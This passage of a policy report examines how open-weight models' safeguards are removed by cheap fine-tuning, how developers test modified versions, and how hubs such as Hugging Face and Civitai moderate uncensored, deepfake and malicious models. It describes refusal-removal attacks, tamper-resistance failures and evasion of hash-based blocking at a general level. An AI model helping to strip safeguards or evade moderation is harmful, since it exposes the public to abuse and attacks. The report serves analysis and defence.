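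OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that the company filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, and concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

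Differences between the two studies could explain their results. O'Brien's team tried to remove a subject completely, whereas OpenAI halved the amount of some biology text, and a model trained on fifty documents containing a fact instead of a hundred will probably still learn it. The OpenAI comparison was also much less controlled, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways. On the other hand, gpt-oss is a far more capable model, and OpenAI's tests required more than recalling facts. A strong model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

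Work since then suggests that filtering gives lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, according to a March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, or for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. The reviewers consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. GLM-5.3's base model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the models O'Brien's team trained, so their result may not carry over.

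Cybersecurity is a particularly awkward case because a model needs much the same knowledge to attack software as to repair it, and repairing software is a large part of what customers want. GLM-5.3 also acquired its new hacking skills by practising during post-training, so filtering the pretraining text could not have removed them without damaging the model's general ability to program.

### Training a model to resist changes

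Developers can also use tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a model's safeguards harder to train away. In one method, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts the internal patterns that a harmful answer would depend on.

These methods have tended to perform worse in independent tests than in the papers that propose them. According to Casper and colleagues, those papers often report that a defence withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred training steps, while ordinary safety training lasts for dozens. Some methods last longer, but they usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

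One likely reason for the gap is that a defence can work against the attacks its inventors had in mind but fail against slightly different ones. An attacker can vary the speed of training, the number of steps and, above all, the choice of examples. They can also merge the model with another one, delete some of its weights or compress them, and researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant training against determined attacks of those kinds. A defender has to anticipate all these attacks before release, while an attacker can keep trying indefinitely on a private copy.

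Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The realistic aim is to make this expensive, but they doubt that current methods make it expensive enough. Even an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and only one attacker has to carry it out.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

If outsiders can change a model so easily, testing only the published version will miss much of the risk. OpenAI says that developers assessing an open release should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. It did so for gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace and colleagues describe.

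After removing gpt-oss's refusals, OpenAI trained one version of the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, with web browsing and specialised datasets, and another to be good at hacking. It used its own training software, which few attackers could match. In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four tests and lower on the other three. It could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its high-risk threshold, and it based its verdict on gpt-oss partly on this comparison.

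OpenAI's researchers also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make much difference, given what people could already download. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival models the same hostile training.

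Comparing a model with what is already available makes sense for a single release, but it can mislead over a series. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total danger keeps growing. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make the related complaint that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a shifting baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight.

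They are more critical of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release as an attacker might. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 allowed two weeks for testing and strengthening its safeguards, according to Axios. But stronger refusals help little if an outsider can remove them for $1,200, and a developer can learn how dangerous the model would be without them only by removing them itself.

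The outcome of such a test depends on the attacker that the developer assumes. Zhang proposes that developers specify in writing beforehand the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise one company may report that its model is safe from a lone amateur and another that its model is safe from a funded laboratory, and readers will treat the two claims as equivalent. Wallace's team was unusually clear about its assumptions. Even so, Zhang cites a warning from the machine-learning professor David Krueger that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

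Testers can find out what a base model might become only if they are about as good at post-training as the people they are worried about. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model. GLM-5.2 scored zero on Anthropic's hardest hacking test, and someone testing it in June, with a few weeks of fine-tuning and a modest budget, could easily have concluded that it posed little hacking risk. By August, Z.ai's own post-training had produced GLM-5.3, which could sometimes do the tasks in that test. Most attackers could not repeat that post-training.

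### What a developer can settle before release

The developer's most lasting decision is what to include in the pretraining data. Removing a model's refusals doesn't restore knowledge it never learned. Anyone who wants that knowledge from the model has to find the material and either train on it or supply it with each request. If a developer can separate a subject cleanly from the rest of science, leaving it out could stop many amateurs and delay more capable groups. The developer also determines how the model behaves for people who never modify it, probably the great majority.

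A developer cannot guarantee that a released model's refusals will survive, or choose which documents and tools people connect to it. The developer can estimate what an attacker with a given budget could do today, but computing will get cheaper and training methods will improve.

Casper and colleagues discuss three ways a developer could release a model and keep some control over it: keeping some of its layers on the developer's servers, tying it to particular secure chips, and releasing it in encrypted form. Splitting the model slows it down, because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Many users would be unable to run a model that requires secure chips. Current encryption methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and the leading open models have hundreds of billions or more. None of these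 would be an open-weight release in the usual sense, since users could not run the whole model independently. They might still be useful as a trial period, during which the developer can watch how people use the model and still decide not to publish the rest.

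## What model hubs can enforce

Hugging Face is the dominant model hub. It has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the hub for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that it will stay open to every developer's models and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Civitai, a smaller hub, specialises in models that generate images.

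A hub has full authority over its own website, so it can refuse an upload, scan the files, label them, rank them lower in search results, ask users who they are, delete a model or close an account. But its staff often know too little about the model or the user to use these powers sensibly.

### Why models are hard to judge

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, trained the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum notorious for far-right hate. He then had the model post on the same board, where it left more than 30,000 messages before he switched it off. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that visitors could download the model with one click or try it in their browser. When a graduate student gave it harmless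 tweets to continue, it produced a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser version and one-click deployment, so that only people with some technical skill could run it. Staff debated the matter on the model page's public forum and eventually blocked access completely. At the time the company had no content policy that covered the case and no moderation department like those of the big social networks.

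GPT-4chan was about as easy as moderation cases get. Kilcher had explained its training data in a video he subtitled "This is the Worst AI Ever". Even so, one user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale note that researchers could use such a model to study how to detect toxic speech.

Moderators can judge a photograph by looking at it, but looking at a model's weights reveals almost nothing. Somebody has to run the model, and each request produces only one of countless possible answers. Gorwa and Veale argue that models also differ from posts because they are tools as well as content. A model can reproduce material from its training data, and it can produce harmful material quickly and cheaply for as long as someone keeps running it. GitHub, a site for sharing software, had already struggled with how to moderate tools when it wrote rules for hacking software, which both security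 researchers and criminals use.

General-purpose models are the hardest to judge because the same ability can be used for good or harm. A model that can change the colour of a jacket in a photograph can probably also remove the wearer's clothes. Many uploads also work only in combination with another model. An adapter made by light fine-tuning might teach an image model to draw one actress's face. Someone can combine it with an ordinary image model to make a birthday card, or with a pornographic one to make sexual images of her without her consent. A moderator who examines only the adapter can't tell which use the downloader intends.

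### Rules, scans and labels

Hugging Face now has a content policy that forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", any sexual content involving minors, and models designed to break into computer systems or write malicious code. These rules are sensible, but to enforce each one, moderators must establish something that an uploader can easily conceal, such as what a model is for or whether the person it depicts consented.

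A broader rule can be easier to enforce. 404 Media's July 2025 investigation, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, points out that Hugging Face's policy doesn't explicitly ban models that recreate a real person's likeness. A moderator therefore has to work out whether a model of an actress is meant for sexual images. If Hugging Face banned all models of real people, the moderator would only have to recognise her. But such a ban would also remove models meant for satire. Two of the models 404 Media found depict Vladimir Putin, and someone might well want to use them to mock him.

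Scanning works well when the hub knows exactly what it is looking for. Hugging Face began scanning common types of model file in November 2021, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository*, and later added an outside company's scanner that shows its results before people download anything. These scanners look for malware that comes with a model and could steal the downloader's passwords or take over their computer. They miss some of it, including two malicious models that passed the hub's checks because their files used an unusual form of compression, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

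In November 2026 an independent security researcher checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that five contained malicious additions, and that people had downloaded those five 2,428 times. Two of them had been online for less than a week. *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) confirms that Hugging Face then blocked all five, but a copy of one was still available from Ollama, another popular source of models. The scan may have missed others, because it could find only the kinds of malicious additions it was able to recognise. Still, if one outside researcher can check every public model repository on Hugging Face, the number of repositories doesn't justify the hub failing to check files.

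None of this helps when the problem is the model's behaviour. A language model trained to stop refusing harmful requests contains no hidden program, and its files look like any other model's, so a malware scanner will correctly report that they are clean.

Hugging Face, a company worth $13 billion, could afford to have people briefly review every upload, though it would be expensive. It had about 2.9 million models in July 2026 and 3.27 million in late November, an increase of very roughly 2,500 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing the new models would take about 420 hours a day, or the full working day of some 50 people. Ten minutes is enough to read a model's page and try a few requests, but far too little to learn what a capable general-purpose model can do. The time would be better spent on the models that many people download.

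Visitors can use labels to see who made a model and what it is for, and moderators can use them to find models more easily. But uploaders write most of the labels. They label accurately when they want people to find a model, and stop when an accurate label would get it deleted.

Hubs also rely on their users to report bad models and argue about them in public, as users did with GPT-4chan. This kind of self-government is only as good as the users. In *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the non-profit AI Forensics describes posts on Hugging Face as in effect "a shopping guide" to services for undressing people in photographs. The posts compared these services and scored them on how well they preserved the victim's face.

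### Ranking, gates and identity checks

A hub can make a model harder to find without deleting it by moving it down the search results. This requires less certainty than removal because the hub can easily reverse a mistake and anyone with the link can still get the model. Hugging Face would have many opportunities to do this. When Bouchaud and Semenzin searched for demonstrations tagged as not safe for work, the results included tools for undressing people.

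Gates require visitors to log in, accept conditions or wait for approval before they can download a model's files. The simplest gates record which account downloaded the model, but not why. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which visitors can download only after accepting conditions. Having to promise good behaviour might make an honest person hesitate, but a criminal will promise it anyway. A stricter gate would need someone to read applications and check that each applicant really works at, say, a hospital or a security firm. That is practical for a few dangerous models with a few hundred applicants each, but hard to imagine for a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b.

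Identity checks on Hugging Face mostly protect companies' names. The hub began verifying the profiles of large companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia in 2022, but OODA Loop reports that a scan still found fake accounts posing as Facebook, Visa and SpaceX. One model falsely attributed to the genetic-testing company 23andMe had thousands of downloads before anyone noticed that it contained code for stealing passwords. Verified profiles help careful downloaders avoid such fakes, but the hub still doesn't know who is behind its millions of unverified accounts. A person whose account it closes can therefore open another with a new email address.

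A hub could require identity documents only from people who upload the riskiest kinds of model. Requiring them from everyone would burden millions of harmless users and make anonymous research impossible. Uploaders of these models could move to a hub that doesn't ask for documents, but they would lose much of their audience.

### The Civitai ban

The most informative case of removal comes from Civitai, which in 2025 deleted a whole category of models at once, those meant to produce images of identifiable people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) had measured this category shortly before in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They used Civitai's public interface to collect every model tagged "Celebrity", then examined a smaller set of popular models on both Civitai and Hugging Face in more detail. They found almost 35,000 such model variants, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these nearly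 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

Of 2,000 variants the researchers studied closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models had tags or descriptions advertising sexual use, even though Civitai did not permit sexually explicit images of identifiable people. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so their figures show what uploaders advertised and how often people downloaded the models, but not what the downloaders made. They also could not count models exchanged privately.

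Civitai could have found these models as easily as the researchers did, since its own users had tagged them. But its rules allowed models of real people and forbade only the images those models were most obviously useful for making. Civitai could not see which images people made once they had downloaded a model.

Payment processors, which handle a website's card payments, pressured Civitai because they did not want to be associated with this material. In May 2025 the site announced that it would ban models of real people. 404 Media reports that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had been collecting data from the site, found that it deleted at least 50,000 of them. Their count exceeds that of Hawkins and colleagues because the two teams used different methods at different times. Civitai had hosted these models for years but removed them within about two months once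 its income was at stake.

Civitai gave uploaders short notice before deleting their models. Users had begun organising on Discord when the site first hinted at new rules, and they now downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Someone wrote software to transfer them in batches. By July, 404 Media had found over 5,000 of the deleted models there.

On Hugging Face the models had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not have found them. The archivists built a separate website where visitors could enter a model's old name or address and get a description, sample images and a link to the new copy. Hugging Face's search ranking and labels did not affect people who found models this way.

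The index also accepted a model's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one character produces a different one. Civitai recorded the hash of every model it hosted, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of those it had deleted. 404 Media used their data to find the new copies. With the same list, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies automatically, without a moderator having to decide what "Test model" was for. Social networks already share such lists for known terrorist and child abuse images. The archivists could have got around the check by slightly altering every file, which their software could probably have done, but they would first have had to realise this was necessary.

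The 5,000 re-uploads are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. This may well be an underestimate, since it covers only the copies that one reporter could trace. The count also doesn't show how many people used the copies, which could have had far fewer users than the originals on Civitai, or more. And a list of deleted models doesn't show how many similar models stayed on Civitai under names that didn't mention anyone.

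Hugging Face was slow to respond. More than a week after the first article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up. One of them, intended for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance, had been there for almost five months. The company replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report what they found. It did not answer when asked whether it was looking for such models itself.

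When the reporters sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, it removed some of the models but not all, and left the main uploaders' accounts open. This is hard to excuse, because closing those accounts would have taken little effort. According to Transformer, just a few people seem to have uploaded much of the archive, and one of them mentioned the project in their profile. The uploaders might have returned under new names, but the index's links to their models would have been broken until they uploaded everything again.

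Deleting a model also doesn't stop people from making another. Hawkins and colleagues found that a person can train an adapter on as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes, using a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Someone who has the card and knows how can replace a deleted model with little trouble. But many of the people behind the 15 million downloads probably had neither the equipment nor the patience to train their own.

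### Tools that run on the hub's machines

By 2026 abusers no longer needed a separate model for each victim. Image-editing models can alter any photograph, so an abuser needs only one picture and a short instruction. A ban on models of real people doesn't cover image-editing models, since they don't depict anyone in particular.

Many of them are available through Spaces, small applications that users build and anyone can run in a browser on Hugging Face. Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the top nine image-editing Spaces in the hub's default ranking on 25 June 2026. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and prompted it, in a few plain words, to remove some of the clothing. Seven of the nine did so.

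They also looked for safeguards in the Spaces themselves. They collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the finished images, and none checked the user's instructions or pictures. The language model may have misread some of the code, but it would have to be wrong very often to change the conclusion.

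To learn what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its classifications by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the picture, almost always a woman, and 6.7% concerned a minor.

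Bouchaud and Semenzin seem too confident in regarding 73% as a lower bound on the grounds that they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. They recorded no account details, so they could not tell how many people made the requests. Someone who received an error might have reworded the request and tried again several times, and a person set on making an abusive image might be more persistent than one who wants to restore an old photograph. The true proportion of users seeking abusive images could be well below 73%, though it would still be very large for a tool presented as a photo editor.

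Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloaded models, because Spaces run on its own website and it can switch them off. The researchers informed the company before they published. According to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, released by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) and citing *WIRED*, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning images across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

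This has some merit, because each Space is a separate program by a different author and a single filter may not fit all of them. But Hugging Face could require a Space to have a filter before it appears in search results, rather than building one into every Space itself. The few Spaces that check their images mostly use a detector of explicit pictures that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion, so authors would not need to build their own.

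The hub could also test Spaces before visitors use them. In an update of 5 August, the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce intimate images. This suggests that Hugging Face could find most of the offending Spaces without monitoring users' requests. It does not refute the company's claim about filtering, because testing an application once is much easier than monitoring every request. Some developers might design a Space to produce no such images during the test, and the hub would then need to repeat the test at unpredictable times.

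France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that receives reports of illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The European Union was already preparing to ban AI systems designed for this purpose.

### Models without refusals

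A hub that finds a tool for undressing people in images without their consent has little to weigh up, because that use is wrong whoever does it. Language models that no longer refuse requests are much harder to judge. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, and that many were still there. That is about one in 450 of the models on the hub. The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it misses altered models that uploaders didn't tag, and it may include many copies of the same model in different file formats.

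Hugging Face forbids models designed for unauthorised access or for generating malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". Such a model will answer a question about poisons whether it comes from a novelist or a poisoner. It can also be useful for defence, which safeguards can obstruct, as those on closed models did during the attack on Hugging Face. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how refusals work inside a model, says he feels "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host these models.

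In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. The same uploader still had other models on the hub with their refusals removed, and other people were offering models explicitly marketed for attacks. According to Stokel-Walker, the company did not respond when asked why it had removed that one and left the others.

The company may have judged what the model was designed for by its title, without examining the model itself. If so, it is enforcing a rule about advertising, and an uploader can comply by giving the same weights a duller name. The rule still does some good, since a model with a dull name will attract fewer people who are looking for a weapon. But the other models advertised for attacks broke the rule just as plainly, and leaving them up makes the removal look more like a reaction to a complaint than a policy.

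A hub could instead measure behaviour by giving a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting its refusals. Some uploaders publish the refusal rate as a selling point, so the hub wouldn't always need to run the test. The refusal rate wouldn't be enough to decide whether to delete a model, but it could support a milder measure, such as requiring users to verify their identity before downloading models that combine strong hacking ability with few refusals. Weaker models could stay freely available, because a small model that answers any request but has little hacking ability poses little threat.

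### Whom removal stops

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is a long way from offering the result to everyone. An invented example shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose 10,000 people would use a model to make abusive images: 9,000 casual users would make two each a month, and 1,000 determined users would make 50 each. After the hub deletes the model, 20% of the casual users and 95% of the determined ones find another copy. Someone later uploads the model again and publishes an index, after which 60% of the casual users and all of the determined ones have it.

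| Invented figures | Model on the hub | After removal | After re-upload with an index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users with the model | 9,000 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Determined users with the model | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| All users with the model | 10,000 | 2,750 | 6,400 |
| Images per month | 68,000 | 51,100 | 60,800 |

Removal reduces the number of users by almost three-quarters, but the number of images by only a quarter. After the re-upload, the reductions shrink to 36% for users and 11% for images. The reduction in images depends heavily on how concentrated the misuse is. If determined users made five images a month instead of 50, the original removal would cut the number of images by 64%.

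Casual users may do much of the harm involving intimate images. Only 3.6% of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin logged concerned recognisable public figures. Most of the rest showed people who looked like ordinary members of the public, though some of the pictures may have been AI-generated. A teenager who uses a browser tool to undress a classmate in a photo may make only one image, but one is enough to do serious damage. Many such users would probably not look for the tool if it were not one click away. Removal, ranking and filters in Spaces are therefore worth having, even if none of them hinders a committed abuser.

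Serious cyberattacks are more likely to come from the determined group. A criminal gang that can earn a large ransom won't give up just because a model has disappeared from Hugging Face, and it could easily afford to remove the refusals itself. Deleting a modified model only affects people who don't already have the files, but it can still stop amateurs among them from causing trouble, and it might delay others while software companies fix the flaws the model can exploit.

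The hub's speed therefore matters a great deal. If it blocks a model in the first hour, there may be few copies to re-upload. Civitai's users had two and a half years to download what they wanted before it acted, and its announcement gave them a reason to download anything else quickly.

### Figures that hubs do not publish

The size of these effects is hard to estimate. Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face how many Spaces it had identified as capable of making non-consensual intimate images, how many it had removed, and how it had reviewed them beforehand. She requested answers by 20 August 2026. Her questions suggest that the company does not routinely publish such figures. An outsider would also want to know how long a harmful model stays up after the first complaint, how many people download it in that time, and how often it is uploaded again.

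The number of deletions alone can be a misleading measure of how much abuse a hub prevents. A hub that deletes 50,000 models may have stopped a great deal of abuse or just moved it to another website. A low number could mean that the hub is careless, or that uploaders have learned not to try.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could change what the hub does, but the direction is hard to predict. Huang lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia's engineering could improve, and Nvidia can pay for more moderators. But Nvidia also sells the chips people use to run models and contributes more models to the hub than anyone else, so it would be deciding which of its competitors' models to restrict. Payment processors could influence Civitai because the site needed their services. Nvidia is rich enough to have much less to fear from them, so pressure would more likely have to come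 from governments, large customers or bad publicity.

The Civitai ban is an unusually good chance to measure displacement, because researchers have the hashes of the deleted models and Civitai knows how often people downloaded each one before May 2025. If Hugging Face and other hubs searched their records for these hashes, they could work out how many of the models reappeared, how soon, and what fraction of their former audience followed them.

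## Licences, use policies and model cards

Developers publish documents with the weights to influence how people use copies that no hub can delete. A licence gives people legal permission to copy, change and use the model, often on conditions. An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, such as writing malware. A model card describes the model, including how its developer trained and tested it and what might go wrong.

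A model card gives information and imposes no duties. The rules in a use policy bind people only if the licence includes the policy or they agree to it in some other way.

### What three licences allow

Apache 2.0 is a software licence that many developers also use for weights. It lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model, permanently and for free, and does not forbid any use. People who pass the model on must keep the original notices, and anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses the licence's patent permission. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not allow them to discriminate against any field of activity, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. A developer who wants to ban military uses therefore has to choose another kind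 of licence.

The image model Stable Diffusion came with a licence called CreativeML Open RAIL-M (RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence"). It lets people copy and modify the model but forbids illegal, harmful and deceptive uses, along with certain uses in medicine, law and automated decision-making. If someone breaks these rules, the developer reserves the right to restrict their use of the model. A developer can do that for a service on its own machines, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it to a copy on a disconnected laptop.

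Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has commercial conditions instead. It broadly permits using, modifying and selling the model, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page sets a separate rule for "Model as a Service" businesses, meaning those that let outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Such a business must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, so Amazon would need an agreement before earning anything from the model. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

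The rule does not cover applications that merely build the model into a feature, or companies that pass requests on to another host. But any product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, had only the display requirement (Willison, 2026).

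The three licences treat the same conduct quite differently:

| Conduct | Apache 2.0 | CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Kimi K3 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital uses the model internally to interpret test results | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue sells access to the model | Allowed | Allowed, subject to the forbidden uses | Allowed |
| A cloud company with $5 billion in yearly revenue sells access | Allowed | Allowed, subject to the forbidden uses | Needs a separate agreement |
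| Someone uses the model to harass a colleague | No term against it | Forbidden | A breach only if it is illegal |

Moonshot's only general rule about conduct is that users must obey the law. Its licence is mainly about who makes money from the model.

### Collecting money from hosts

Moonshot has good reason to concentrate on hosts. Few users can run a model as large as K3 themselves, so agreements with a few dozen companies would cover most of its use.

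In August 2026 Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. According to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), the talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that some smaller companies, including the Chinese firm Chinasoft International, had already agreed to share revenue.

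The negotiators still had to settle which revenue to count, what usage data Moonshot would receive and how anyone would audit the hosts' sales, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始"海外收租"了*. These details matter because hosts run K3 on their own machines, where Moonshot cannot count the requests. A host that owed 30% and reported only $7 million of its $10 million in sales would keep an extra $900,000. Moonshot can easily find out that a company offers K3, because the company has to advertise it, but Moonshot needs the right to inspect the company's accounts to find out how much it sold.

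Separate agreements can also add rules that the public licence lacks. Databricks, a data and AI company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build a competing product. Moonshot's public K3 licence has no such ban. A host's paying customers may therefore have fewer rights than someone who downloads the weights for free.

Moonshot also has influence over hosts that does not depend on its licence. Wallstreetcn reports that the cloud company Modal worked with Moonshot to offer K3 on the day of its release, and that DigitalOcean checked its version against Moonshot's benchmarks. A host that refuses to pay might still get the weights, but it could lose this help and so start selling the next model days or weeks after its competitors.

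### What comes with popular models

Moonshot wrote its own terms, but most developers use standard ones. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 307 models, of which 223 used Apache 2.0.

The researchers did not count the usage policy for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500. Alibaba publishes that policy on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so many people who download Qwen have probably never heard of it. Even those who have could argue that Apache 2.0 permits use without those limits. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail over the policy in such a dispute.

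If copyright protects weights, nobody normally has permission to copy a model released without a stated licence. The strictest legal terms would then apply to the 75 models without one, even though their developers did the least to set terms.

To measure the cards' safety content, the researchers searched them for keywords based on a list of risks from the US standards agency NIST. They report safety-specific content in 376 cards. That count is probably too high. Their keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count. The number of keywords in a card depended much more on who made the model than on how many people downloaded it. Meta's and Google's cards contained many keywords, while Qwen's contained few.

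Many model cards with a safety section still contain little that readers can act on. Chae and colleagues criticise warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" that don't describe what was tested or how the model failed.

One proposal would change licences, use policies and model cards. A standard "safety card" would state which models a new model descends from, whether its developer trained it on another model's output, and how it responds to direct and disguised harmful requests. Developers would agree on a template for use policies. A revised Apache 2.0 licence would explicitly cover models and their output, with the use policy attached so that the two could no longer contradict each other.

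The safety card would help a hospital choose between two adapted models, but it would do less against malicious uploaders, who can leave it blank or enter false information. The revised licence would remove a contradiction, but it would no longer count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which may put off developers who care about the label. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits over these terms would be difficult. They also want hubs to make downloaders acknowledge the risks and to restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. Much of the enforcement would then depend on the hubs' staff, who already have difficulty judging models.

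### What happens when people modify a model

A use restriction on an original model achieves little if it disappears from modified versions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested how often this happens. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and tried to trace which models were derived from which.

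Uploaders can name a model's parent in a "base model" field, which the researchers' software read first. It then searched the model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and the models' names for endings that indicate a compressed version. After discarding names that matched no model on the hub, it had 1,033,781 links between parents and children. The researchers checked a sample of 417 models against GPT-5's reading of the same records. By that measure, about 94% of the links were correct, and the software had found about 94% of the links it should have. It wrongly assigned a parent to about three in ten of the models that had none.

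The researchers took all this evidence from what uploaders wrote and did not compare the weights, so a model whose uploader conceals its origin is missing from the family tree. An uploader who hides a model's parent is also unlikely to repeat the parent's restrictions, so the study may underestimate how often restrictions disappear.

Xu and colleagues found 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and 133,812 descendants within ten steps, where each fine-tuning, merger or compression counts as a step. The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If every original starts with one, then

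share remaining after *h* steps = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also checked how often public records were good enough to determine which terms applied to a descendant. The records were adequate for only 38% of models one step from the original, more than half at some of the next few steps, 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", because from there on the records are inadequate for at least 80% of models. The term understates the problem, since the records are already inadequate for most models at the first step, where a hospital's fine-tuned copy would be.

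A missing restriction does not prove a breach. The original terms may still apply in law, but a person who downloads the descendant cannot easily tell whether they do. The study covers only licences. Warnings in model cards are probably no more likely to be carried over, because repeating them is just as voluntary and a warning about the original might be wrong for the new version.

Merged models can also have parent models with conflicting licence terms. When only some of the parents had use restrictions, 6.6% of uploaders gave the merged model a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all of them did. This difference is small, and missing information is a much bigger problem.

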